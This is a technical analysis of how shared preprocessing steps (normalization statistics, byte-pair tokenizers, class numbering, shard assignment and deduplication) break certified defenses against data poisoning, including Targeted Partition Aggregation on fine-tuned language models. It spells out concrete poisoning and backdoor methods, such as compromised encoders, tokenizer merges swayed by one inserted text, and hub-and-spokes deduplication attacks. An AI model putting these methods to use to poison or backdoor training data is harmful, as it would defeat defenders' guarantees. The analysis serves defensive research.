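Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. Chen and colleagues used about 2,500 poisoned images on the same dataset, which they describe as 0.5% although it is 5% of 50,000. Both counts are also far above SS-DPA's figure of 124, which is for label flips. Even if a defender wrongly claimed that this figure covered 124 insertions, neither attack would refute the claim.

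An attacker would refute that claim by inserting at most 124 images, or altering at most 62, and changing a prediction whose claimed radius is that large. Researchers could test this with existing tools by poisoning CIFAR-10 within that budget, retraining SimCLR, fitting the 250 linear classifiers, and comparing the votes on triggered images with those from clean training. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the budget might be tight. On ImageNet-100, their attack needed to poison about 0.2% of the data to succeed more than half the time. That would be 100 images for CIFAR-10, but success rates may not carry over between datasets.

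### Encoders trained elsewhere

A defender can download a pretrained encoder instead of training one on the dataset. If the attacker could not influence the encoder or the data it was trained on, the encoder is a constant, like a mean computed before the attack. The sub-models can then use good features without losing their certificate against general poisoning.

That is a substantial assumption for models trained on data from the open internet. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a way to detect triggered inputs, notes that attackers can either poison web-scale training data or publish a compromised encoder. *DSBA* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind, in which a model provider controls all of pretraining and builds in triggers that are hard to see. The attack works only on customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

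A certificate is still mathematically correct when the encoder is compromised. Suppose a downloaded encoder gives every cat image containing the attacker's trigger the features of a truck, and 250 sub-models trained on clean shards vote unanimously for "truck". Changing this prediction would take more than 124 insertions or removals in the ensemble's own training set. But the attacker chose the prediction, and the large certified radius may give the defender unwarranted confidence in it.

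The certificate can also miss part of an attack when the same images enter both the encoder's pretraining data and the defender's dataset. Suppose an attacker posts ten photographs on a public website. The encoder's developers collect them for pretraining, and the defender later collects them for the shards. A radius of ten covers removing the photographs from the shards while keeping the encoder fixed. But without the attacker, the encoder would have been different too, and the certificate does not cover that change. An encoder whose training data predate the attack avoids this problem.

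### Targeted Partition Aggregation and fine-tuned language models

This assumption is hard to avoid with language models, because 100 examples are far too few to train one from scratch. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-use experiment, all 500 sub-models started from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model. Each was trained on its own shard of 100 examples using LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, so the sub-models differ only in those additional weights.

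Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), gives a narrower guarantee than DPA. DPA certifies that an output will not change at all, which they call stability. TPA certifies that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful output, which they call validity. Validity is often more useful for text, since many changes of wording are harmless.

To find the radius, TPA calculates the fewest vote changes that would make the target win. The attacker takes votes from the leading option and gives them to the target. If the leader drops to the runner-up's count before the target has overtaken them, the attacker must then take votes from both, and so on down the ranking. Suppose "bird" has 10 votes in the earlier example, where "cat" has 150 and "dog" has 60. Changing 46 votes is enough to make "dog" win, but making "bird" win takes at least 70.

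In the tool-use experiment, where any other valid tool call counted as harmful, the median radius of 249 shows that the sub-models agreed almost unanimously on a typical prompt. Agreement fell when the sub-models shared more of the model. Ghitu and Wicker trained additions to only the last three layers, leaving the first 13 unchanged, and the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy from 67% to 54%. Responses were about six times faster in this setup because the sub-models could share the computation for the unchanged layers. The lower agreement suggests that the near-unanimity depended on what the sub-models learned from their shards as well as on their common starting point.

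The certificate treats the pretrained weights as fixed. The same is true in a second set of experiments, in which Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned three language models on human preferences between pairs of replies. They state that these certificates cover only manipulation of the preference data. With 20 shards and a budget of nine changes, TPA certified that an attacker could not force the first targeted harmful token for 54.78% of prompts with OLMo-1B and 26.19% with Gemma2-2B.

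The defense was also tested against an actual attack, which poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen company or topic. For OLMo-1B and the target "Tesla", the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against an ensemble of 20. The attack did not change the pretrained weights, so voting could limit its effect. A backdoor already in those weights would have been in all 20 sub-models before they were trained on any preference data.

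## Normalization statistics and other fitted numeric transforms

Levine and Feizi found a leak of this kind in the published code for RotNet, which they had borrowed. They trained DPA's sub-models with the same design as that code's baseline, an ordinary supervised network. The baseline code normalizes each color channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It used constants derived from the entire training set even when it trained on a small subset. Levine and Feizi call this a minor error and corrected it by computing the constants on each subset.

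The error is probably minor when comparing accuracies. In a certified defense it would be serious, because a mean shared by every sub-model reduces every certified radius to zero.

The usual precaution is to compute normalization constants from the training set only. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), for example, does this for CIFAR-10 so that no information passes between training and test images. This precaution does not keep one shard's data out of another shard's sub-model.

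### How far one image moves a mean

Suppose n values have mean m, and an attacker inserts one more value, x. The new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1), so the shift is

(nm + x)/(n + 1) − m = (x − m)/(n + 1).

All CIFAR-10 images have the same number of pixels, so a channel's mean is the average of 50,000 image means, each between 0 and 1. The red mean is 0.4914. Adding one all-white image raises it by 0.5086/50,001, or about 0.00001, and adding one all-black image lowers it by about as much. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, about 385 times the change from the white image.

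The shift is still large enough to survive rounding in 32-bit floating point. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.49 are about 0.00000003 apart, so the mean moves by about 340 of these steps. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.247, turns this into a shift of about 0.00004 in the normalized red values, so every sub-model trains on slightly different numbers.

The proof makes no exception for slight changes. DPA treats training as a black box, so the defender does not know how a shift of 0.00004 will affect a vote, and training can amplify very small differences.

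A defender could take advantage of the small size of the shift by analyzing how the sub-models train. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) derives certificates by analyzing the training process, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) seeks exact ones. For the cat photograph, with its radius of 45, such an analysis would have to show that a sub-model votes the same way for every red mean within about 0.0005 of the original, and likewise for the other constants. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining its approach with aggregation but leaves this to future work. Until someone does this, a shared mean invalidates the whole certificate, although nobody appears to have published an attack that changes a vote through a shared mean.

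### Ranges, missing values and principal components

Hu and colleagues describe a preprocessing step by how many of the other training examples change when one example is replaced, and by how far the most affected one moves. They assume every example is a vector of length at most 1. In the table, n is the size of the dataset, p is the largest number of missing values, σ is the smallest standard deviation of any feature, and δ is a gap between variances, explained below.

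| Transform | Examples that can change | How far each can move |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) | all n | 2/(nσ³) + 2/(nσ) |
| Min-max scaling | all n | no bound given |
| Mean imputation | p | 2/(n − p) |
| Principal components | all n | about 12/(nδ) |

Min-max scaling maps the smallest value of a feature to 0 and the largest to 1. Suppose the values range from 0.50 to 0.51, and an attacker inserts a single 1.00. A value of 0.51 then maps to 0.02 instead of 1, and all the clean values fall in the bottom fiftieth of the range, however large the dataset is. An attack is plausible here, since one record could make a useful feature nearly invisible to all 250 neural networks. Decision trees would vote the same way, apart from rounding errors, because they split on the order of the values, which scaling preserves.

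The same transform can be safe on photographs. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, so if the dataset already contains both extremes, no insertion can widen the range. An attacker could only narrow it, by removing every image that contains a 0 or every image that contains a 255. If each channel has a 0 in at least 1,000 images and a 255 in at least 1,000 images, no set of 999 changes can alter the transform.

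Mean imputation fills each missing value with the average of the values that are present, so it affects only the shards with missing values. Suppose 10 of 250 shards of medical records have missing values, and the vote gap is again 90. An attacker who makes r changes alters at most r shards directly, and the new average alters at most 10 others. The winner is safe if r + 10 ≤ 45, which gives a radius of 35. The formula ⌊G/(2s)⌋ would give only 4 even with s = 11, because it counts those 10 sub-models again for every change. The radius of 35 holds only if the test record has no missing values. Otherwise, the shared average would be part of the input to all 250 sub-models at prediction time.

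Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the first few. Its stability depends on δ, the smaller of two gaps in variance, one between the last direction kept and the first one dropped, and the other between the first two directions. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1, replacing one example moves any other example by at most 0.0024. With δ = 0.0001 the bound is 2.4, which is useless because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. When two directions have almost the same variance, a single example can determine which one the pipeline keeps.

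### What carries over from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much replacing one record can change the probability of any output. The parameter ε sets this limit, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Preprocessing undermines the calculation of ε much as it undermines a vote certificate, because replacing one record can change all n preprocessed records. A simple analysis that treats all n records as replaced can multiply ε by n.

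Hu and colleagues obtain a better bound by going from one preprocessed dataset to the other in two stages. They first move every shared record from its old preprocessed value to its new one, then replace the one record that differs. Ordinary differential privacy covers the second stage. For the first, they define a smooth version of differential privacy, which bounds how much the output changes when the records move by a limited total distance. That distance is at most the product of the two numbers in the table. For standard scaling, the product does not grow with the dataset, because each of the n examples moves by an amount proportional to 1/n.

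The resulting loss of privacy can be small. For the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to a computed statistic, mean imputation with p of n values missing raises ε to ε(1 + 2p/(n − p)), an increase of 22% if 100 of 1,000 values are missing. Standard scaling raises it to ε(1 + 4/σ³). With σ = 0.5 that is 33ε, which is a substantial loss of privacy but far smaller than 50,000ε.

The two-stage argument also bounds the number of changed votes. In the imputation example, replacing the average changes at most 10 votes, and replacing the poisoned records changes at most r more. The defender can also use the count of affected examples after converting it into a count of affected shards.

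The distance bound helps in differential privacy because the algorithms add noise and respond smoothly to small movements in the data. It does not carry over to DPA because DPA assumes neither property of its sub-models, and a vote cannot change by a small amount. That leaves only the number of changed examples. Standard scaling changes all n, so every shard is affected and the radius is zero.

Hu and colleagues' bounds also assume that the dataset belongs to a well-behaved collection, for instance one in which δ is never tiny. An attacker may violate that assumption. Hu and colleagues remove it with Propose-Test-Release, which calculates how many records would have to change before the dataset became badly behaved, adds noise to that number, and does not train if the result is too low. A vote certificate can use the same kind of distance without the noise, which only protects privacy. But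 the distance must be to the nearest dataset on which the transform's output differs at all, because the proof needs the principal components to be identical and a large δ only keeps them close to their old values.

### Equalized images and batch normalization

Some steps that look like dataset normalization are harmless. Histogram equalization, which spreads an image's brightness levels more evenly across the whole range, is a per-example step if it uses only that image's pixels. Equalizing against an average histogram of the whole dataset would be a shared step. Levine and Feizi tried the per-image version on German traffic signs, which were photographed in very different light. With 50 shards, accuracy rose from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median radius from 20 to 23. The benefit was larger with 100 shards, probably because a small shard is less likely to show every kind of sign in every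 kind of light.

Batch normalization is a network layer that rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current training batch. If each batch comes from a single shard, those statistics are part of that shard's training, and the proof holds. The proof fails if a program trains several sub-models at once and pools their batch statistics to save time. At prediction time, the layer normally uses averages stored during training. If it is left in training mode, it uses the mean and variance of the test batch instead, so the vote on one photograph depends on the other photographs in the batch.

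### Choosing a repair

Computing the statistics separately on each shard, as Levine and Feizi did, restores the full radius with no further proof. Each sub-model must then normalize the test photograph with its own shard's statistics. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, a shard's red mean would typically differ from the overall mean by less than 0.02, and the published DPA accuracies already reflect any resulting loss. Small shards cause more problems for other transforms. A feature may take only one value within a shard, which makes its standard deviation zero, and 200 photographs yield at most 199 principal components.

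Constants fixed in advance are simpler still, provided the attacker could not have influenced them. They are already common for images. *VOLTA* (2026) normalizes CIFAR-10 with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in every channel, and a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Normalization in the mnist example* calls this a frequent choice for many datasets. The constants need not be accurate. At least one published CIFAR-10 model uses a standard deviation of 0.2023 for the red channel, about a fifth below the 0.2470 given in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*. For tabular data, the defender can fix a plausible range, such as 0 to 120 for age, and clip anything outside it.

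A defender who wants to keep statistics from the whole dataset can round them, but the number of decimals matters. Papers usually give the CIFAR-10 means to four decimals, with green as 0.4822. A fast.ai forum thread, *For cifar dataset how was the stats array calculated*, gives the green mean to five decimals as 0.48216, just above 0.48215, the boundary between rounding to 0.4821 and 0.4822. Two all-black images are certain to lower the mean past this boundary, and one may be enough, so rounding to four decimals protects against one change at most.

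Rounding to two decimals gives means of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 and standard deviations of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. The blue mean, 0.44653 before rounding, is the constant that the fewest image changes could push across a rounding boundary. One change moves it by at most about 0.000011, and the boundary at 0.445 is 0.0015 away, so no set of 130 changes can alter any of the six constants. An ensemble of 250 sub-models never has a radius above 125, so this rounding does not reduce any of its radii.

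Rounding works here because there are only six numbers to protect. Keeping 50 principal components of a CIFAR-10 image takes 153,600 numbers, and some will almost certainly be so close to a rounding boundary that one image could change their rounded values.

Robust statistics such as the median help when values have no natural limit. One enormous income can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, but it moves the median only to a neighboring value. If the median is computed over the whole dataset, even that small change can affect every partition. Rounding the median can prevent this. After r insertions or removals, the median lies within about r/2 places of its old position in the sorted list. If the values at both ends of that range round to the same number, the rounded median cannot change.

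## Tokenizers, vocabularies and label indexes

When an attacker inserts an example, a mean changes slightly, and rounding can hide the change. A vocabulary changes only by gaining or losing whole strings, and in most text pipelines, counts over the whole dataset determine which strings it includes.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model then looks up a vector for each number. The vocabulary is the list of available tokens, usually built with byte-pair encoding.

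### How one inserted text changes a merge

Byte-pair encoding began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words.

1. Split every word into single characters, which are the first tokens.
2. Count every pair of neighboring tokens in the dataset, leaving out pairs that cross a word boundary.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
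4. Recount the pairs and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Many programs also save the merges in order, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains. To tokenize new text, they apply the merges in that order.

Suppose a dataset contains "the" 900 times, "this" 100 times and "he" 99 times. The pair "t h" occurs 1,000 times and "h e" 999 times, so the first merge creates "th", and "the" becomes "th" + "e". If an attacker adds one text containing "he" twice, the count for "h e" rises to 1,001. The first merge then creates "he" instead, and "the" becomes "t" + "he" in every shard. That one text changes the tokens that every sub-model trains on, so the sensitivity is k and the certified radius is zero.

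Recounting leaves 900 cases of "th e" in the original dataset and 900 of "t he" in the poisoned one, so the next merge makes "the" a single token in both vocabularies. But the original vocabulary also contains "th" and the poisoned one contains "he", so the words "this" and "he" still split differently. Further merges would probably add the missing token to each vocabulary. Differences near the end of the merge list are more likely to last, because few or no merges follow them.

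Two vocabularies with the same tokens can still produce different sub-models. Token numbers usually follow the order of the merges, so if "th" and "he" swap places in that order, each starts training with the random vector the other would have had. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenizers and built a combined vocabulary to give each string the same starting vector in every model.

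### Near-ties late in the merge list

A margin of one would be rare among the first merges but is normal among the last. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on web pages from C4, a public text collection. Beyond roughly the first 10,000 merges, a token's frequency was approximately proportional to 1/i^α, where i is its position in the list. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, α was 2.764.

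On such a curve, the count f of the token at position i exceeds the next token's count by about αf/i on average. At position 200,000, a token that occurs 10,000 times has an average gap of 0.14 occurrences. Counts are whole numbers, so most neighboring tokens there must have counts that are equal or differ by one.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) provides a second indication. Deleting every token with fewer than 256 occurrences from a large vocabulary removed about 115,000 tokens. Only 256 different counts are possible below that threshold, so on average about 450 tokens shared each count.

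To exploit a near-tie, an attacker needs to know the vocabulary size, the rules that split text into words, and roughly how often the strings near the cutoff occur. Published merge lists help with some of this. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order of the merges to estimate what kinds of text a tokenizer was trained on, and finds that the important splitting rules are easy to infer by inspection. Keeping the vocabulary secret offers limited protection. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary by querying the model, although this took about 820 million queries.

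A merge list gives the order of the counts but not the margins between them. The attacker can estimate the margins from similar public text, or insert more copies of a string than necessary. The certificate counts inserted examples, not characters, so a long document that repeats a string thousands of times counts as one example. Getting a chosen string into the vocabulary is therefore fairly easy. Choosing which string it displaces, or predicting how 250 retrained sub-models will vote, requires much more exact knowledge.

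### Word lists, weights and selected features

Older text classifiers often keep the N most common words and ignore the rest. If N is 10,000 and the words ranked 10,000 and 10,001 occur equally often, one inserted text can swap them. The swap may affect only the shards that contain one of the two words if the pipeline numbers words by frequency, but if it numbers them alphabetically, a new word beginning with "aa" can shift the numbers of nearly all the others.

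Inverse-document-frequency weights give rare words more influence. A common formula is log(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. Adding one document to a set of 50,000 raises the weight of every word not in the new document by about 0.00002. If the new document contains a word that previously occurred in only one document, that word's weight falls from 10.82 to 10.13. Either change affects every shard, because every weight depends on N.

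Feature selection can also invalidate a label-flip certificate. Label flips cannot alter a tokenizer or a document frequency, but they can change which features are selected if a pipeline keeps the 1,000 most strongly correlated with the label. Target encoding has the same problem. It replaces a category, such as a city, with the average label of its examples, so flipping the label of one example from a city changes the inputs in every shard that contains that city.

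A fixed hash function can replace a shared list of words or categories. The pipeline then computes each word's column number from the word alone, just as DPA computes an image's shard from the image alone. Some words will share a column, which may reduce accuracy, but inserted text cannot change the column numbers of other words.

### A new class name can renumber all the others

Many programs number class names alphabetically. For CIFAR-10, this makes airplane 0, cat 3, deer 4 and truck 9. If an attacker inserts one image labeled "aardvark", aardvark becomes 0 and every other class moves up by one.

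Adding one example labeled "aardvark" to a ten-class training set means that each sub-model needs eleven outputs, even if its shard contains no aardvark. Even with the same random seed, the larger final layer generally gets different starting weights for the original classes. All 250 sub-models can therefore change, so the certified radius is zero. Removing the only example of a class can also change every sub-model, because it makes the final layer smaller.

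The consequences are worse if part of the pipeline still uses the old numbers. Suppose the sub-models use 4 for cat, but the program that counts the votes has a saved list in which 4 means deer. It would count the cat photograph's 150 votes as votes for deer. One inserted image would then change the prediction, although the defender would probably notice because accuracy on ordinary photographs would also collapse.

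The solution is to set the list of class names before collecting data and discard any example whose label is not on it. This preserves isolation because each example is checked on its own. Numbering the classes separately in each shard would also preserve isolation, but the ensemble would have to compare votes by class name, because a shard with no airplanes would use 0 for automobile while other shards use 0 for airplane.

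### Evidence that text changes vocabularies and models

Tong et al. and Jain et al. studied privacy, but their experiments also measure how much one source of text affects a tokenizer. Both groups used about 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on half of the sites, and tried to infer from each vocabulary which sites those were. They report AUC, the probability that their method ranks a randomly chosen site from the training data above one from outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

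With 200,000 tokens, Tong and colleagues reached 0.771 and Jain and colleagues reached 0.875. Jain and colleagues looked for rare tokens that a site uses often, on the theory that the site's own text pushed those tokens over the cutoff. These results show that one site can leave a detectable trace in the vocabulary. But a site averages about 400 pages, so the results do not show how often a single page would leave one. The site owners were also not trying to influence the tokenizer.

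Spam had a more visible effect on GPT-4o. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 46.6% of the model's Chinese tokens longer than two characters as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. GPT-4o repeated the polluted tokens correctly 54.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for ordinary Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens, repeated the same strings perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was common in pretraining data but absent from later training.

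*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effect of the cutoff itself. It compares strings that narrowly made it into a vocabulary with strings that narrowly missed, which should otherwise be similar. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, having its own token raised a string's probability by a factor of up to 17. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

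*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers and finds that the choice of tokenizer has an effect in every language, especially those with little training data. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2025) tests phrases built from unusual combinations of tokens and finds that splitting the same phrases differently reduces hallucinations by 90% in Llama 3.1.

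These studies compare whole tokenizers or deliberately awkward phrases, so they probably overstate how much one changed merge would affect an ordinary prediction. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much is Enough?* that about 20% of the vocabulary accounted for over 80% of their test text. Most test inputs would contain few of the rare tokens that one inserted text can add or remove.

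### Evidence of attacker control

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled poisoning experiment. They estimated that pages related to one performer made up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, then checked this by mixing such pages into the Pile, a public text collection, at that ratio and training a new tokenizer. The performer's name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary (185,946), and other ratios gave clearly different positions. Someone who controls 0.5% of the text can therefore add a chosen token and roughly choose its rank. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this could produce a chosen prediction.

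*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (2026) describes an attack that aims to sabotage a model. The attacker edits the tokenizer and embedding files of a published model, and a developer then transplants that vocabulary into another model. Someone who can only insert training text cannot carry out this attack, because they do not control those files.

No published experiment appears to show inserted text changing a partition ensemble's vote through a retrained tokenizer. In one plausible attack, the attacker chooses a rare string that occurs in the test input and inserts a training document that repeats it often enough to make it a single token. With 250 shards, only one receives the document, so the other 249 sub-models may never see the new token during training. At prediction time, they would receive an untrained vector instead of the familiar tokens that used to spell the string. This could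 disturb many votes at once, but the attacker would still need enough of them to move to the same rival class.

### Comparing the repairs

Feeding text to the sub-models as bytes removes the learned vocabulary. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every dataset, so the full radius remains. Byte sequences are longer, though. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 GB of text for a byte-level model, compared with 278 GB and 471 GB for two models with learned vocabularies. However, the byte-level model was more robust to typing errors and similar changes than models with standard tokenizers.

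A tokenizer fixed before the attacker could act also keeps the full radius, including one that comes with a pretrained model. Reusing tokenizers is already common, and Meta's OPT models use the one from GPT-2. An old tokenizer may suit new data badly. For example, T5's cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages need. The loss may be small for ordinary English, since Reddy and colleagues found that their measures of tokenizer quality improved little beyond 150–180 GB of training text.

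Training one tokenizer per shard also restores isolation, but makes the votes harder to compare. Token 500 may mean different strings in different sub-models, and two sub-models may begin the same answer with different tokens, such as "th" and "the". The ensemble can instead vote on complete answers or on the next character, whose probabilities can be computed from each model's token probabilities. Classifiers avoid this problem if they vote for class names. Small shards will still yield poor vocabularies. When Reddy and colleagues trained byte-pair vocabularies of about 41,000 tokens, those from the smallest samples shared only about 58% of their tokens with one trained on 900 GB. Even those samples were far larger than a shard of 100 examples.

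The defender can instead keep a shared tokenizer and prove that its merges cannot change. The proof requires a cap, c, on how much one text can add to the count of any pair. Inserting or removing one text then changes the difference between two pairs' counts by at most c. If the pair chosen at each merge leads every other pair by at least M, q changes cannot alter the first merge when qc < M. The unchanged texts are therefore split into the same tokens before the second merge, and the same argument applies to each later merge. As with a rounded mean, the radius is the smaller of q and ⌊G/2⌋.

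The defender must fix the number of merges in advance, because stopping at the first narrow margin would make the stopping point depend on the dataset, which is another leak. A short merge list is easy to obtain, since truncating a long one gives the same tokenization as training a smaller vocabulary from the start, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

The list may have to be very short. Suppose c = 1 and the pair at position i has a count of 1,000,000/i. The average margin is about 1,000,000/i², which falls below 45 after about 150 merges, and some earlier margins will be narrower than average. The list could be longer if the defender ignored harmless changes of order. *Data Mixture Inference* notes that merges can trade places without changing the tokenization if each token involved appears only on the left or only on the right. The pairs "t h" and "h e" fail this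 test because "h" appears on both sides. To ignore harmless changes, the defender would have to number the tokens independently of merge order, and the margin at the final cutoff would still need to be wide.

Two defenses from the privacy experiments do not restore the certificate. Deleting tokens that occur fewer than 64 times only creates a new cutoff, since removing one text can lower a token's count from 64 to 63. Randomizing the merge order left the AUC at about 0.71 because the evidence was in which tokens existed, not in their order. Limiting each site's contribution reduced the AUC to 0.523 with 12,000 tokens, but the AUC was 0.725 with 200,000. Such a limit makes a margin proof possible, but only if the margins are wide.

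## Shard assignment, deduplication and filtering

A shared mean or vocabulary changes how examples are represented but leaves each example in its shard. In some pipelines, one example can also affect which shard other examples are assigned to, or whether they are used in training. This happens when a pipeline assigns shards by position, removes near-duplicates, or keeps only the most common or best-rated examples.

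### Sorting the images and dealing them out

With DPA's pixel-sum hash, each image's shard depends on that image alone. An attacker can choose a poisoned image's shard by adjusting a few pixels, but gains nothing, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned image lands in a different shard.

SS-DPA instead numbers the images in its sorted list from 0 and assigns image j to shard j mod k. Flipping a label doesn't change this order, but inserting an image can move nearly every other image to a different shard.

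If an attacker adds an all-black image to 50,000 photographs split into 250 shards, the image sorts to the front and every other image moves back one place, into the next shard. The groups of images stay together, so shard 8 now holds what shard 7 held before. If every sub-model trained with the same random seed, 249 of the 250 sub-models would reappear under new numbers. But Levine and Feizi use the shard number as the seed, so the sub-model for each group now trains with a different seed.

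Inserting an image in the middle of the list also breaks up the groups. If the new image is inserted at position 25,000, the first half of the list stays in place and the second half moves up by one. Each shard keeps about 100 of its 200 images and replaces the other 100 with images from the shard before it. All 250 sub-models change, whatever seeds are used. The attacker can aim for the middle by choosing the brightness of the new image's first few pixels.

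Downloading an encoder that the attacker could not influence removes the other leak in SS-DPA, but the certified radius against insertions is still zero if the defender keeps the sorting rule. Replacing that rule with a hash fixes this.

This repair, replacing sorting with hashing, reduces accuracy and robustness only slightly. Levine and Feizi preferred sorting because it makes the shards equal in size. Extra examples help a small shard more than a large one, so for the same total, equal shards should give the highest average accuracy. In their tests of SS-DPA, sorting gave higher average sub-model accuracy in eight of nine experiments, but the difference was usually small. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, the median radius was 124 label flips with either rule, and with 1,000 shards it was 387 with hashing and 392 with sorting. The median fell most on MNIST with 3,000 shards, from 645 with sorting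 to 606 with hashing.

### Shuffles and equal-size splits

A more common way to split data is to shuffle the examples with a fixed random seed and cut the list into equal parts. The fixed seed makes the split reproducible for one dataset, but the proof compares two different datasets. If one example is added to a dataset of 50,000, the same seed usually produces an unrelated order. With 250 shards of 200 examples, each old example then has about a 1 in 250 chance of staying in its shard, so a shard keeps fewer than one of its examples on average.

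Splitting the list without shuffling it changes fewer images in each shard but affects just as many shards. If the first 200 images go to shard 0, the next 200 to shard 1, and so on, an image inserted at the front pushes the last image of each shard into the next one. Every shard changes by one or two images, so s = k.

Some programs assign images to shards by hash, then even out the shard sizes by moving the overflow from each full shard to the next. Inserting one image can then displace an image from each full shard in turn. Discarding the overflow avoids this, as long as a fixed rule chooses which images to discard from each shard using only the images that hashed to it.

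Splitting by position is sound if the attacker can only alter records, not add, remove or reorder them. If a hospital numbered its records before the attack and assigns shards by record number, altering one record changes only one shard. With this split, the ensemble tolerates 45 altered records for the cat photograph, compared with 22 under a content hash.

This distinction may matter for the tool-use experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, who describe 500 shards of 100 examples each. A hash would almost never put exactly 100 examples in each of 500 shards, so either 100 is an average or the split was probably by position. If the split was by position, the median radius of 249 would hold for examples altered in place but not for insertions.

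### Exact copies

Removing exact copies is harmless when all copies hash to the same shard, because the pipeline can then remove them by looking at that shard alone. Levine and Feizi define the training data as a mathematical set, so it cannot contain the same labeled image twice. Even if the pipeline keeps the copies, an attacker who inserts 1,000 copies of one poisoned image changes only one shard and at most one vote.

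Copies of an image with different labels go to the same shard if the hash ignores labels, but may go to different shards if it includes them. Suppose shard 12 contains a photograph labeled "cat", and the attacker inserts the same photograph labeled "airplane", which goes to shard 90. Suppose also that a deduplication program keeps only the copy whose label has the smaller class index, which here is "airplane". The program would remove the photograph from shard 12 and keep the new one in shard 90, so one insertion would change two sub-models.

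The same can happen when images become identical only after processing. The German traffic-sign photographs range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. Levine and Feizi resize them to 48 by 48 for training but hash the originals, so that the certificate counts changes to the original images. Two different originals in different shards could become identical after resizing. If the pipeline then removed one as a duplicate, the sensitivity would be 2.

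It would be at most 2, because identical images form separate groups and deduplication keeps at most one image from each. Near-duplicates do not form such groups, because image A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C.

### One image that removes forty others

Suppose 40 cat photographs lie in 40 different shards, and no two are similar enough to count as near-duplicates, so the deduplication program keeps them all. An attacker then inserts an image that closely resembles each of the 40, and it goes to a 41st shard. The program now finds a cluster of near-duplicates and keeps only the most central image, which is the attacker's. Forty shards each lose a photograph and one gains the attacker's image, so a single insertion changes 41 sub-models.

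The sensitivity is therefore at least 41. With a vote gap of 90, the corrected radius is at most ⌊90/82⌋ = 1. Two such insertions aimed at different photographs could change 82 sub-models, and 46 changed votes are enough to overturn the prediction. Some programs delete every image that has a near-duplicate, including the new one, which lowers the count to 40, but the radius is still at most 1.

Forty is not an upper limit. Debenedetti and colleagues give a geometric construction that they call hub-and-spokes. Suppose the program compares feature vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and treats two images as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least α. Let the hub be the vector (1, 0, …, 0), and let spoke i be

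(α, 0, …, 0, √(1 − α²), 0, …, 0),

where the second nonzero entry is in position i + 1. Each spoke has similarity α to the hub but only α² to any other spoke. With α = 0.9, that is 0.81, so the program keeps all the spokes until the hub appears. There are d − 1 spokes, so with 251 dimensions or more, one image can affect all 250 shards. Because s is a worst case over all datasets, the radius is zero.

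The attack is easier with text. A common deduplication method finds passages of a certain length that occur in more than one document and removes them. If it removes every copy, an attacker can write one document that quotes a passage from each of 250 articles in 250 different shards, and all 250 articles will lose a passage. The attacker does not need to find articles that resemble each other or write a document that resembles any of them as a whole.

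No published experiment appears to have changed a partition ensemble's vote this way, and losing one photograph out of 200 would probably change few votes. But an attack in privacy research has exploited the same weakness and shown that a stated guarantee was false.

### How deduplication broke a privacy guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to discover whether a particular example was in the training data. Their attacker could insert examples and query the trained model. Deduplication helps such an attacker because the target's presence determines whether the inserted images are kept.

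In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker inserts a copy of the target image with the wrong label. If the target is already in the dataset, a deduplication program that deletes all copies removes both images. Otherwise, the mislabeled image stays and the model learns the wrong label, which the attacker can detect by querying the model. This works better than testing for the target directly, because a mislabeled image has a stronger effect on the model.

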